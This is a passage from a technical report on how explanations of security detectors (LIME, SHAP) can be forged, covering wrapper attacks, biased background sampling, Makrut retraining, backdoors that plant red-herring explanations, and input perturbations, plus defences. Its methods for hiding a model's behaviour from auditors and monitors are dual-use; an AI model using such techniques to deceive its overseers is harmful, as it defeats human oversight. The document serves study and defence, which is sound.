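Slack, Hilgard and colleagues published the best-known attack of this kind in 2020. It exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP query a detector with artificial rows. The attacker puts a wrapper program in front of the real detector and adds a harmless model, trained without the feature to be hidden. The wrapper estimates whether each row could have come from a real item. If so, it returns the real detector's score; otherwise, it returns the harmless model's.

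Real items therefore get the same scores as before, while the explanation method mostly learns about the harmless model. For the hypothetical site with a young domain (Y), no HTTPS (H) and a login form (L), the average scores might change like this:

| Known features | none | Y | H | L | Y, H | Y, L | H, L | Y, H, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
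| With the wrapper | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The two ends stay the same because they come from real rows, the background sites on the left and the flagged site on the right. The harmless model produces everything in between. It ignores the domain's age, so learning that the domain is young changes nothing when at most one other feature is known. The age has an effect only at the last step, from 0.85 to 0.90, where the real detector takes over from the harmless model. SHAP gives that step a weight of 1/3, so

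φ(Y) = 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.017.

The same calculation for the other features, and the LIME model with the weights used earlier, give these explanations:

| | Young domain | No HTTPS | Login form |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, detector alone | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| SHAP, with the wrapper | 0.017 | 0.342 | 0.442 |
| LIME, detector alone | 0.478 | 0.144 | 0.278 |
| LIME, with the wrapper | 0.022 | 0.389 | 0.489 |

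The young domain's share of the total falls from 54% to 2%. An analyst who reads this explanation will examine the login form and probably never look up the registration record.

Some of the usual checks would not reveal the forgery. The SHAP shares still add up to 0.80, and a second run would give the same result. The false explanation even does better than the honest one when the top features are removed, because each removal creates an artificial row, which the harmless model scores. With the wrapper in place, removing the login form, then HTTPS, then the domain age takes the score from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, an average height of 0.30. Removing the features in the honest explanation's order gives an average height of 0.55, which looks much worse.

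The attack depends on telling artificial rows from real ones. This would be impossible in the three-feature example, because a real site could have any combination of the three. It is easier in a table with many features, where mixed rows can contain combinations that no real item has. By the valid-query theorem, if the wrapper passed all valid rows to the real detector, a method that queried only valid rows would return the same explanation with or without the wrapper. LIME seems more vulnerable than SHAP. According to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), SHAP is easier to defend because its artificial rows are more realistic.

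The original demonstration used classifiers built to be racist. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a set of Florida offenders' records that researchers use to predict reoffending.

A supplier who controls the whole system can more simply explain a different model. Noppel describes an attack in which the attacker trains several harmless models and, for each item, explains the one whose verdict is closest to the real model's. In the example, the harmless model gives the site 0.85, which is also above the alert threshold of 0.80. Its SHAP shares are 0 for the young domain, 0.325 for the missing HTTPS and 0.425 for the login form. They add up to 0.75 instead of the expected 0.80, so an analyst who added them up would notice the difference, unless the supplier rescaled them first.

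TreeSHAP with tree paths uses the detector's trees and never queries the detector, so a wrapper has no queries to intercept. However, a supplier who keeps the model secret could run TreeSHAP on the trees of a harmless model instead.

### Swapping scores between neighbours

In output shuffling, which Yuan and Dasgupta introduced in 2023, the attacker scores the items with a model that ignores a particular feature, ranks them by score, and then swaps some neighbouring scores according to that feature. The attack does not depend on recognising artificial rows.

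Suppose a model that ignores HTTPS gives 0.82 to a site with HTTPS and 0.78 to the next site in the ranking, which has none, and that only the higher score raises an alert. Swapping the two scores moves the alert to the site without HTTPS. The analyst now sees that site instead of the other only because of HTTPS, although the list contains the same scores as before.

SHAP can miss the swap, possibly because it explains one row at a time, while the swap depends on which other items are in the list. The effect on any one item is limited to the distance between neighbouring scores, so the attack matters most near the threshold.

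### Choosing the background rows

An attacker can also leave the detector alone and change what SHAP compares the item with. SHAP in effect calculates a set of shares for each background row and averages them:

share of a feature = Σ wⱼ × φ(zⱼ),

where φ(zⱼ) is the feature's share when row zⱼ is the only background row, and wⱼ is the weight of that row. In an honest sample all rows have equal weight. Selecting rows with a small φ(zⱼ) lowers the result, although every row is real and the calculation is correct.

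In the earlier example, the young domain's share is zero if every background site also has a young domain. If an insider replaces only half the background with such sites, the share falls from 0.433 to 0.217, but the background's average score rises from 0.10 to 0.25. Anyone who knows the detector's usual average could notice the rise.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how to avoid this giveaway. In its scenario, an auditor receives all of a company's scores for two groups, such as men and women, and finds that the averages differ. The company replies that the difference comes from other features it may legitimately use. The auditor wants to test this claim with SHAP, but for privacy reasons the company hands over only a sample of the rows behind the scores.

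The company selects the sample to minimize the sensitive feature's share while keeping the sample's scores close to those in the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The auditor then runs SHAP on the sample and gets exactly the result the company reported. Reproducing an explanation from the same rows therefore does not confirm that it is fair.

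Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on models trained on four datasets about people. The attacks cut the sensitive feature's share by a median of about 90% for reoffending and bank marketing, and about 50% for income and crime in US communities. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the attacks because they compared only scores, which the company had taken care to preserve. The same tests wrongly flagged an honest company at most 5% of the time, and they reliably caught an earlier attack that altered background rows instead of selecting them.

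The attack hides one feature at a time and does not affect the tree-path version of TreeSHAP, which uses no background data. It targets explanations of the gap between two groups, which a developer or auditor would use more often than an analyst examining a single alert. However, explaining a single alert involves the same averaging over background rows, and all alerts usually share the same rows.

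### Retraining the detector against LIME

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) introduced Makrut, an attack that retrains the model so that LIME explains it wrongly. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's scores, but the verdict depends only on which side of a threshold a score falls. An attacker can therefore change the explanation without changing the verdicts by moving scores that stay on the same side. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, scores of 0.10 and 0.79 lead to the same verdict, as do 0.81 and 0.99.

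In the three-feature example, retraining can greatly change the explanation without changing any verdict. Suppose the site's average scores come from a single background site, so each is the score of one row. In the original detector, only the flagged site scores above 0.80. Now suppose retraining produces the same scores as the wrapper, except that the row with an old domain, no HTTPS and a login form scores 0.79 instead of 0.85. All eight verdicts match the original detector's, but LIME's coefficient for the young domain falls from 0.478 to 0.049.

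In this example the verdict still depends on the domain's age, because the same site with an older domain would score 0.79 instead of 0.90 and would not trigger an alert. A counterfactual explanation would show this, even though LIME does not.

Hegde and colleagues stress that their attack works even if users can verify that the answers come from the model itself. A check for wrappers would therefore not detect it. The attack can also make LIME's explanations uninformative for the whole model, or produce a chosen explanation only when an item carries a particular marker.

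### Backdoors that change the explanation

A backdoor is a hidden reaction that someone trains into a model. The model behaves normally unless an item carries a certain marker, in which case it gives the result the attacker wants. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) extended this idea to explanations. They trained the model to give normal verdicts and explanations on ordinary items, and the attacker's chosen output on marked ones.

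The attacker can change the explanation, the verdict, or both. Noppel and colleagues consider changing both the most practical option for malware. If a marked file received a benign verdict but the explanation still listed signs of malware, an analyst would become suspicious. The attacker therefore wants the explanation to point to harmless features, which the researchers call a red herring.

In his thesis, Noppel tested this on a neural network for Android malware, using a dataset of 129,728 apps. The marker was a set of web addresses that did not affect what an app does. On average over ten runs, the manipulated model classified all the marked malware as benign. In 99.9% of cases, the top ten features in its explanations matched the ten harmless features he had chosen. For one malicious app, the explanation originally included the permission to display windows over other apps, but with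 the marker it listed ordinary properties such as internet access and an entry in the phone's app menu.

On unmarked apps, the manipulated model's F1 score was 0.672, almost the same as the original's 0.679, so an operator who compared only F1 scores would see nothing wrong. However, the detection rate rose from 70% to 81% and precision fell from 66% to 57%. These averages imply about two-thirds more false alarms, which a team that still had the original model could notice. About 88% of the top ten features also stayed the same on unmarked apps, so most explanations would look familiar.

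The Android attack targeted plain gradients. An attacker has to know which explanation method the analyst uses. In Noppel's tests on small images, a model trained to fool one method did not generally fool another. But he also trained models that fooled three methods at once, so using several methods does not guarantee protection if the attacker can guess which ones.

Forged explanations can also deceive software. SentiNet, a defence for image classifiers, uses explanations to find the part of an image that might be a marker. With an ordinary backdoor, its measurements separated marked from unmarked images almost perfectly. When the backdoor also preserved the original explanation, a classifier using the same measurements was right at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

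### The fairwashing attacks on security data

Mia and Pritom tested six attacks on their tables of phishing pages, Windows programs, intrusions and online shops. They used logistic regression, XGBoost and two neural networks. Four of the attacks are fairwashing attacks, and the other two alter the item itself.

For each table they chose one feature to hide: HTTPS for phishing, the young-domain marker for shops, a failed-login marker for intrusions, and, for malware, a header field called Subsystem, which Windows reads to determine what environment a program needs. One sentence in their paper assigns HTTPS to the shops and the young-domain marker to phishing, but the paper's own counts show that these are swapped. The HTTPS counts add up to 235,795, the number of phishing and legitimate pages, and the young-domain counts add up to 1,140, the number of shops.

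They print one example for each attack:

| Attack | Example | Hidden feature before | Hidden feature after | Difficulty, in their rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | phishing, XGBoost | HTTPS second, average SHAP value 0.10 | last, near zero | easy |
| Wrapper | shops, neural network | young domain first in about 60% of SHAP explanations, always third in LIME | lower in SHAP, outside LIME's top five | medium |
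| Makrut | intrusions, neural network | failed logins first, LIME value 0.35 | third, 0.14 | hard |
| Selective background data | intrusions, logistic regression | failed logins count in one direction | count in the opposite direction | hard |

Mia and Pritom conclude that all four attacks are highly effective. The published evidence supports this well for the wrapper. Its accuracy stayed close to the original detector's on every table, and Mia and Pritom report similar explanations for the other combinations of data and model. In the intrusion data, however, the wrapper mistook about 9% of the test rows, which were real, for artificial ones and scored them with the harmless model. This apparently did little damage, but a buyer cannot assume that a wrapper affects only the explanation.

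The evidence for output shuffling is weaker. Mia and Pritom tried three variants, and only the simplest hid the importance of HTTPS. SHAP still showed it in the other two, one of which swapped scores more aggressively and the other with a certain probability.

The comparison probably also exaggerates the success of the simplest variant. The detector in the "before" column uses HTTPS directly, while the one in the "after" column starts with a model that ignores HTTPS and then uses it only to swap neighbouring scores. XGBoost classified 99.6% of these pages correctly, so most scores are presumably close to 0 or 1, and swapping neighbours changes them very little. A SHAP value near zero may then be fairly accurate, because HTTPS has little effect on the scores. Mia and Pritom do not report how much the swaps changed the scores, which is needed to measure how much the attack hid.

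In the printed example, Makrut lowered the intrusion detector's F1 score from 82.13 to 76.89, a loss that the developers of the original model could hardly miss. A customer who received only the retrained model could not make that comparison, although a rival product might do better. On the other three tables, the F1 score remained similar. The intrusion example is also a mild test of concealment, because Mia and Pritom derived the hidden marker from the number of failed logins, which remained in the table as a separate column. An analyst could still find much the same information there.

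Selective background data had the most uneven results. With logistic regression, Mia and Pritom report a 200% reduction in the importance of failed logins. A 100% reduction would have brought the importance to zero, so a 200% reduction means that it kept its size but changed sign, and the feature appeared to count in the opposite direction. This could badly mislead an analyst, but it is not what Mia and Pritom define as fairwashing.

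Mia and Pritom also saw strong effects on neural networks. With both the tree-specific and model-agnostic SHAP methods, the hidden feature's importance stayed stable while that of other features changed. This seems to conflict with Laberge and colleagues, whose attack cut the hidden feature's importance by a median of about 90% on the marketing data, where every model was a tree ensemble. Laberge and colleagues used 200 background rows and Mia and Pritom used at most 100, but the data also differed, so the cause is unclear.

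The experiments show that an attacker can change which features appear important, but they cannot show how often this would lead someone to close a real alert, because no analysts took part. Three of the four attacks are designed to preserve the detector's verdicts on real items, so the analyst would still see the alert. In the fourth, output shuffling, a swap near the threshold can change which items raise an alert.

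### Who gains from hiding a security feature

A company has a clear motive to hide its model's use of race or sex, since discriminating may break the law, but nobody forbids a phishing detector to use a domain's age. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several attacks on tabular data that researchers tested on records of credit, reoffending, income or crime. Mia and Pritom applied such attacks to security by choosing a column and treating it as sensitive. They mention that someone might want approval for a biased model, but do not explain who would want to hide a model's use of HTTPS or failed logins.

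A supplier might tamper with explanations to hide a detector's reliance on a shortcut. For example, a phishing detector trained on the PhiUSIIL data might rely heavily on missing HTTPS. If an explanation ranked HTTPS near the top during a trial, the buyer could infer that the detector may miss phishing pages that have a certificate. Hiding the feature could save the sale, and it would cost the supplier less than collecting better training data. The deception would work best on a buyer who tests with the same public data. A trial on the buyer's own web traffic could reveal the missed pages whatever the explanations showed.

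An insider might want to hide a gap in detection, for instance so that the detector ignores a machine from which they copy files. Adding the machine to a list of exceptions would be easier than tampering with the model, but colleagues could read the list, and they can't read the weights of a neural network. A forged explanation would help the insider only if someone examined an item that the detector had cleared. Analysts mostly look at alerts, but they might examine cleared items in a random check or when investigating why the detector raised no alarm.

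For an intruder, the explanation is a secondary target. *eXIAA* (2025), which concerns images, notes that attacks on explanations have received little attention because they have demanding requirements, such as access to the model or the ability to change its weights. An intruder with that much access to a detector could make it miss the attack, and forging the explanation as well is worth the effort only if the intruder expects someone to look at it. These requirements are not an obstacle for a supplier, who already has the access.

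Some motives are less sinister. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* points out that a company might treat unusual queries differently to protect privacy or to stop others from copying its model. A security supplier has another reason, because an accurate explanation can show a fraudster which feature to change. Finding a wrapper would therefore not prove that a company meant to deceive its customers, but the explanations they receive would still be wrong.

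The original motive, hiding discrimination, can also apply in security. A detector of fraudulent shops that relied on the country of registration might flag many honest traders from one region, and a detector of insider threats scores an organisation's own employees. A supplier accused of discrimination would have the same reason as a bank or an employer to hide its model's use of a feature.

The most plausible of these scenarios seems to be a supplier concealing a weakness, because this requires no break-in and the customer usually cannot inspect the model. Such a supplier would hardly need the more elaborate attacks, since choosing a favourable background or explaining a simpler model takes less work, and the supplier could present either as an ordinary technical decision.

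All these results come from laboratory experiments. Neither Mia and Pritom nor Laberge and colleagues report a case in which someone tampered with the explanations of a security product in use. This is weak reassurance, because a successful forgery can leave the product's verdicts unchanged, so a customer would have little reason to investigate.

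## Tampering through the item being checked

The owner of a flagged website can change the row that the detector and the explanation method use by rewriting the page, getting a certificate or moving to another domain, but cannot retrain the detector or choose the background rows. People who write malware or send network traffic have similar options.

### What the attacker wants to change

In plain evasion, the attacker changes a malicious item until the detector scores it as benign. The explanation changes too, but this hardly matters to the attacker because analysts rarely open items that raised no alert.

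An attacker can also try to change the explanation without changing the verdict. The site still raises an alert, but the analyst sees harmless-looking reasons and may close the alert as a false positive. Mia and Pritom call this an I-attack because it targets only the interpreter (the explanation method). A CI-attack misleads both the classifier and the interpreter, as the red-herring backdoor for Android malware also aims to do.

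Some attacks change the verdict but leave the explanation unchanged. According to *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), this can hide the tampering, but theoretical work on robust attributions has focused mostly on attacks that leave the verdict unchanged.

Most attackers seem better off evading the detector, since this keeps the item away from analysts. Changing only the explanation makes sense mainly for an attacker who cannot get the item's score below the detector's threshold.

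### From images to malware

Researchers first demonstrated these attacks on images. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* credits Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) with the first one. They altered an image in small steps, each chosen to change the explanation as much as possible, and required the predicted class to stay the same. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) then made explanations match a target of their choice. As Warnecke and colleagues describe it, the attacker looks for a small change δ to the item x that minimises

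distance(g(x + δ), target explanation) + γ × distance(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where f is the model's output, g is the explanation, and γ sets how heavily a change in the output counts against the attack.

Sarpong and Commey explain why such changes exist for many neural networks. The output of these networks is made of flat or sloping pieces that join without a gap, but the slope can jump where two pieces meet. For example, a model might output the larger of two features, u and v. At u = 0.50 and v = 0.49, the output is 0.50 and depends only on u. At u = 0.49 and v = 0.50, the output is still 0.50 but depends only on v. Changing each feature by 0.01 moves all the importance from u to v. Each explanation is correct for its own item, but an analyst would see two nearly identical items with completely different reasons.

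The survey lists nine attacks that alter an item to change its explanation. Seven concern images, including AttaXAI from *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), and one concerns text. Only the attack by Kuppa and Le-Khac, in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security* (2020), uses security data. They attacked gradient-based explanations of neural networks for PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. Their method uses a small sample to estimate what data rows and explanations normally look like, then searches for a minimal change that moves the explanation towards a target. In a test on 1,000 Android apps, they reported changing the explanation without changing the verdict at success rates of at least 97.5%.

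### Two attacks that mostly failed on tables

Mia and Pritom tried this attack on their four tables, using one of their neural networks. They found no published code, so they programmed the main steps themselves. They took 50 items from each table and counted an attack as successful if the verdict stayed the same and the new explanation came close to the target.

The attack succeeded on four of the 50 shops (8%) and never on phishing, malware or intrusions. Zero successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of about 6%, but not 97.5%. The attack was also slow, taking nearly two hours for the 50 shops and 22 hours for the 50 Windows programs.

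Even the one successful attack shown in the paper changed the explanation little, with a rank correlation of 0.975 between the order of the features before and after, where 1 means an identical order. An explanation can pass the paper's test without changing much if it was already close to the target. The attack also set the lengths of the domain name and its ending to decimal values. A real domain name can't have a length like 14.3 characters, and rounding such a value might undo the effect on the explanation.

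The second attack, by Baniecki and Biecek (2022), uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random variants of the data, keeps the best ones and combines them. It favours variants whose SHAP values, and whose order of features, are closest to a target. Mia and Pritom again measured the result by Spearman's rank correlation,

r = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the number of places that feature i moved and n is the number of features. In their printed example, a malicious Windows program scored by logistic regression, r was 0.92. In all other cases it was between 0.95 and 1.

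They describe the changes in the example as swaps between neighbours, mainly low in the ranking. If the correlation covers all 29 features in that table, some features must have moved several places, because swapping 14 separate pairs of neighbours would still give 0.99. Even so, the attack did not give the program a substantially different explanation.

Some of the altered values were far higher than any in the original data. Logistic regression shows why this can happen. In log-odds, a feature's SHAP value is

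weight × (value − background average),

so for a given background, the only way to raise a feature's share is to move its value further from the average. If the weight is 0.1 per standard deviation, a share of 1.0 requires a value ten standard deviations away. The resulting explanation would be accurate, but it would describe a program that probably could not exist.

### Why tables are harder to attack

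An attacker can't change a yes-or-no feature slightly, the way they can change a pixel's colour by an amount nobody can see. The hypothetical site with a young domain, no HTTPS and a login form has three such features, which allow only eight rows. If its average scores come from a single background site, only the flagged row scores above 0.80. Any change to that row then removes the alert, so an attacker can't change the explanation and keep the alert.

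Dependencies among features restrict the attacker further. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing key challenges of adversarial attacks and defenses in the tabular domain*, stress that altered rows must respect these dependencies, or they will stand out from real data. An attacker who raises the number of packets in a connection also changes the number of bytes, and perhaps the duration. With files, the attacker must also turn the altered row back into a working program. Warnecke and colleagues expect that applying the image attacks directly to code would usually break it.

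Tree ensembles are also hard to attack by following gradients, because their scores are flat between thresholds. These flat scores may partly explain why the genetic attack did poorly on trees, though that attack does not need gradients. They cannot explain why Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack failed, because Mia and Pritom tested it only on a neural network.

Mia and Pritom's reimplementation may also have been weak. They could not compare it with the original code, and published descriptions often leave out settings an attack depends on. They ran the genetic algorithm for up to 500 rounds on linear and tree models but only 20 on neural networks. The survey describes a closely related attack by Baniecki and Biecek that alters the data used to estimate explanations rather than one flagged item.

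The original Android data also gave the attacker more features to change. The version that Warnecke and colleagues used has thousands, while Mia and Pritom's tables have between eight and 29. Mia and Pritom let the genetic attack change only numerical features, and the shop table has three of those. Their results therefore show that these versions of the attacks failed on these tables, but a better attack might still work.

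*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Dombrowski's attack to a table of 10,000 phishing and legitimate pages with 38 features. All the altered rows kept their verdicts, but LIME's explanations changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new explanations was only 0.131, where 1 means the same proportions and 0 means no relation.

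LIME's own randomness probably accounts for some of this. On the same data, without any attack, two LIME runs shared only 56% of their top ten features. Shreekumar and colleagues do not give the cosine similarity between two runs on an unaltered row, so the effect of the attack alone is unknown. Their 100% "attack success rate" is the share of verdicts that stayed the same. It is not comparable with Mia and Pritom's 0%, because to count as a success there, an attack also had to make the explanation reach a target.

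The explanations from Shreekumar and colleagues' own detector, XSEC, changed much less, with a similarity of 0.754. XSEC learns fixed groups of features during training and builds each explanation from a few of them, which probably limits how far an altered row can shift the explanation. The researchers caution that an attack designed for XSEC might be more effective.

### Five attacks on four datasets

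Rajhans and Khawarev measured how altered rows affect verdicts and SHAP values. They used a phishing table with 10,000 rows and 48 features, together with the network datasets UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021. Each attack could change every feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

- FGSM takes a single step in the direction that most increases the detector's error.
- PGD takes ten smaller steps of the same kind.
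- ZOO estimates that direction by changing features slightly and comparing the scores.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error.
- HopSkipJump sees only verdicts and searches for the boundary between them.

FGSM and PGD need gradients, so Rajhans and Khawarev used them only on a neural network. They used the other three attacks on a random forest and XGBoost. All five are evasion attacks, and any change in the explanation is a side effect.

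They summarised the results in a robustness index, the detector's accuracy averaged over attack sizes ε from zero to the maximum:

robustness = (1 / ε_max) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε.

| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy without attack | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | Robustness, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
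| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

ZOO fails against XGBoost because the model's scores are flat between thresholds, so most of ZOO's small test changes have no effect and it moves in an almost random direction. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not help on the phishing data. Square Attack, which does not estimate gradients, reduced XGBoost's robustness on the same data to 0.362. A developer who tested XGBoost only with ZOO would therefore wrongly conclude that it is very hard to evade.

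An attack's settings also affect how strong it appears. PGD is usually stronger than FGSM, but against the neural network it appeared weaker until it used larger steps, which made it the stronger of the two.

The ZOO attack changed almost none of XGBoost's phishing verdicts but did shift its SHAP values. Each of the model's 200 trees has its own thresholds, so a small change to an input can move it to a different leaf in several trees. This changes the features' contributions to the score without moving the score across the alert threshold.

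Such a shift is not necessarily an error, but it becomes a problem if the leading features change so much that an analyst checks the wrong thing. Rajhans and Khawarev measured the average size of the shifts but did not test analysts.

### What the stability index measures

To compare the detectors' explanations, Rajhans and Khawarev proposed an Explainability Stability Index:

stability = 1 − (1 / ε_max) × ∫ D(ε) / D(ε_max) dε.

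D(ε) is the drift, the average change in a feature's SHAP value at attack size ε. The formula divides the drift by its value at the largest attack size, so the index measures how early the drift levels off but not how large it is.

In an invented example, detector A's drift jumps to 0.01 at the smallest attack size and stays there, so its stability is close to 0. Detector B's drift grows steadily from 0 to 1.00, so its stability is 0.5. B gets the better stability score even though its SHAP values move up to 100 times as far.

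| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

The lowest figure, 0.056 for XGBoost on HIKARI-2021, is probably the lowest the index can go in this experiment. Rajhans and Khawarev used ten attack sizes, including zero. If they averaged the drift the same way as the accuracy, the index is 0.056 when the drift reaches its full size at the smallest nonzero attack. ZOO's smallest changes therefore seem to have shifted the SHAP values as much as its largest ones, but that shift could have been large or tiny at every attack size.

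Rajhans and Khawarev interpret XGBoost's lower index values as a sign that its explanations are more fragile than a random forest's, and suggest using the index to choose between models. The index cannot support this, because under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021 XGBoost scores as more stable even though its raw drift was about ten times as large as the forest's. The raw drift values are not directly comparable either, because XGBoost's SHAP values are in log-odds and the forest's are in probability. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge both problems. When they repeated the ZOO comparison with five random seeds, the forest had the higher index every time on UNSW-NB15, but only three times on NF-ToN-IoT.

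Tolay's test is better suited to this comparison because units and overall size don't affect it. XGBoost's top five features changed more than a random forest's, which is some evidence that XGBoost's explanations are less stable. However, the test used only one dataset and small changes that no attacker had chosen.

### Altered rows that no website could produce

None of the five attacks checks whether an altered row is possible. According to Rajhans and Khawarev, the 48 phishing features take only two or three values each. The standard deviation of a feature that is either 0 or 1 is at most 0.5, so a limit of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of at most 0.15. An attack could raise the HTTPS feature from 0 to 0.15, a value no website can have, but not to 1.

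A real site owner can do so by getting a free certificate, which changes the feature by at least two standard deviations. The limit therefore rules out some of the cheapest changes a site owner could make, while allowing others that nobody could make. In the network data, the attacks could also change the number of bytes without changing the number of packets to match. The robustness figures measure how the detectors respond to altered numbers, so an operator cannot use them to estimate how many phishing pages would get through.

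The same limitation applies to Rajhans and Khawarev's attempted defence. They used Square Attack to make altered copies of some training rows, added these to the training data in an amount equal to 25% of the original set, and retrained the detectors. On phishing, XGBoost's robustness to Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its accuracy on unaltered rows fell by only 0.001. The forest's robustness rose from 0.184 to 0.340 on UNSW-NB15 but fell from 0.769 to 0.720 on phishing.

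Retraining on one kind of attack may not help against others, although XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 also became somewhat more robust to ZOO (by 0.045) and HopSkipJump (by 0.081). The comparison covers only accuracy under attack, not whether retraining made the SHAP values steadier.

### What an attacker can cheaply change

A realistic test would start from what the attacker controls. Rajhans and Khawarev point out that the maker of a phishing page chooses most features of the page's address and structure, while a network attacker can shape the traffic but must keep related measurements consistent. The examples in the table are based on how each item works.

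| Task | Usually cheap to change | Costly or outside the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | address length, subdomains, page title, HTTPS | a form that collects the password, the bank's real domain |
| Malware | file size, readable text, compilation time in the header | functions the program needs, a trusted publisher's certificate |
| Intrusions | timing, packet sizes, amount of data sent | the target's port and protocol, the server's replies |
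| Fraudulent shops | phone number, e-mail address, social media links, HTTPS | a long registration history, a way to receive payments |

With money or effort, a fraudster can avoid the young-domain marker by buying an old domain or breaking into an established site. Some of the fraudulent shops in Mia and Pritom's data lacked the marker.

An attacker who makes such changes does not need to attack the explanation method. For the hypothetical site, again with a single background site, the scores and SHAP values would be:

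| Version of the site | Score | Young domain | No HTTPS | Login form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.433 | 0.133 | 0.233 |
| With a certificate | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| On an older domain | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Either change brings the score below the 0.80 threshold, and the explanation correctly drops the feature that no longer counts against the site. Checking the explanation method would reveal nothing wrong. The weakness is in the detector, which relies on features that a fraudster can change while continuing the fraud.

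The alert can also survive such a change. If the owner of the invented shoe shop adds a link to a real business profile, the score might fall from 0.93 to 0.83. The analyst still gets the alert, but without one of the reasons for it. The remaining explanation is accurate, but it makes the shop look less suspicious than before, which is the aim of an I-attack. An analyst who suspects this can give more weight to evidence that the owner cannot easily alter, such as customers' payment records.

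### Explanations as information for attackers

An explanation can also help an attacker who never tampers with it, because it reveals something about how the detector works. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (2020) concludes that developers should weigh the benefit of a more interpretable detector against a higher risk of evasion.

In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, Sánchez Collado (2026) studied detectors and other models used in electricity networks and found that explanations can help attackers poison training data and copy a model, as well as evade detection. He expects transparency rules to give more people access to explanations, including external auditors and the companies that integrate the systems. Kuppa examined similar risks from counterfactual explanations.

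These findings are a reason to limit who receives detailed explanations, but analysts still need them. A takedown report should leave out the detector's scores and feature shares, because the hosting company may forward the report to the site's owner.

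## Testing and protecting explanations

Before a company uses a detector, someone has to approve it and its explanations. This reviewer cannot prove that nobody has tampered with the explanations, but a few tests make most kinds of tampering harder to hide. To run them, the reviewer needs real items that the supplier has not seen, enough queries to the detector, and control over the explanation software.

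A reviewer who receives only finished explanations from a remote service is in a much weaker position. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* cites experiments by Merrer and Trédan in which exposing a dishonest service took an impractically large number of queries. The purchase contract should therefore include access for testing. Reading the explanations carefully is no substitute for that access. In a study by Schneider and colleagues, described in the same survey, manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 people who judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly.

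### Record versions and control changes

The reviewer lists everything that can change an explanation: the model file, the background data, the explanation program with its settings, and the program that turns items into rows. She computes each file's hash, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. She stores the hashes where the detector's operators cannot edit them. Every later change needs a second person's approval and a signed log entry.

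This step catches an insider or intruder who swaps the model or the background rows after approval. The warning sign is a hash that does not match or a change without a log entry. The step takes little time but can delay urgent updates. Rerunning a few hundred fixed items after each update also shows which scores and explanations have changed.

A customer cannot hash the files of a detector that runs on the supplier's servers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes running hosted language models on protected hardware that reports hashes of the model, its settings and the surrounding code. This could also work for a detector if the supplier agreed.

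An attacker who knows about the hash check will tamper with the model before anyone computes the first hash. If the supplier delivers a model with a backdoor, the hash will match every time. The later tests are also unlikely to find the backdoor, because the reviewer does not know which marker triggers it. The survey lists backdoors among the attacks that existing defences do not clearly address.

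### Draw new background rows

SHAP's result depends on the background rows it compares an item with, so the reviewer draws her own rows at random from recent items and recomputes the explanations. Explanations vary even between honestly drawn samples, so she needs several. According to Laberge and colleagues, some SHAP programs use only 100 randomly chosen background rows, even when the user provides more.

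A reviewer who draws 19 random backgrounds of her own can compare the share that each one gives to domain age with the share from the supplier's rows. If the supplier's rows were also a random draw from the same population, their share would be the lowest of the 20 only 5% of the time. If it is the lowest, she has reason to ask how the supplier chose the rows. There may be an honest answer, such as that the supplier's other customers see older domains. If she checks many features, she needs more draws, because some values will be lowest by chance.

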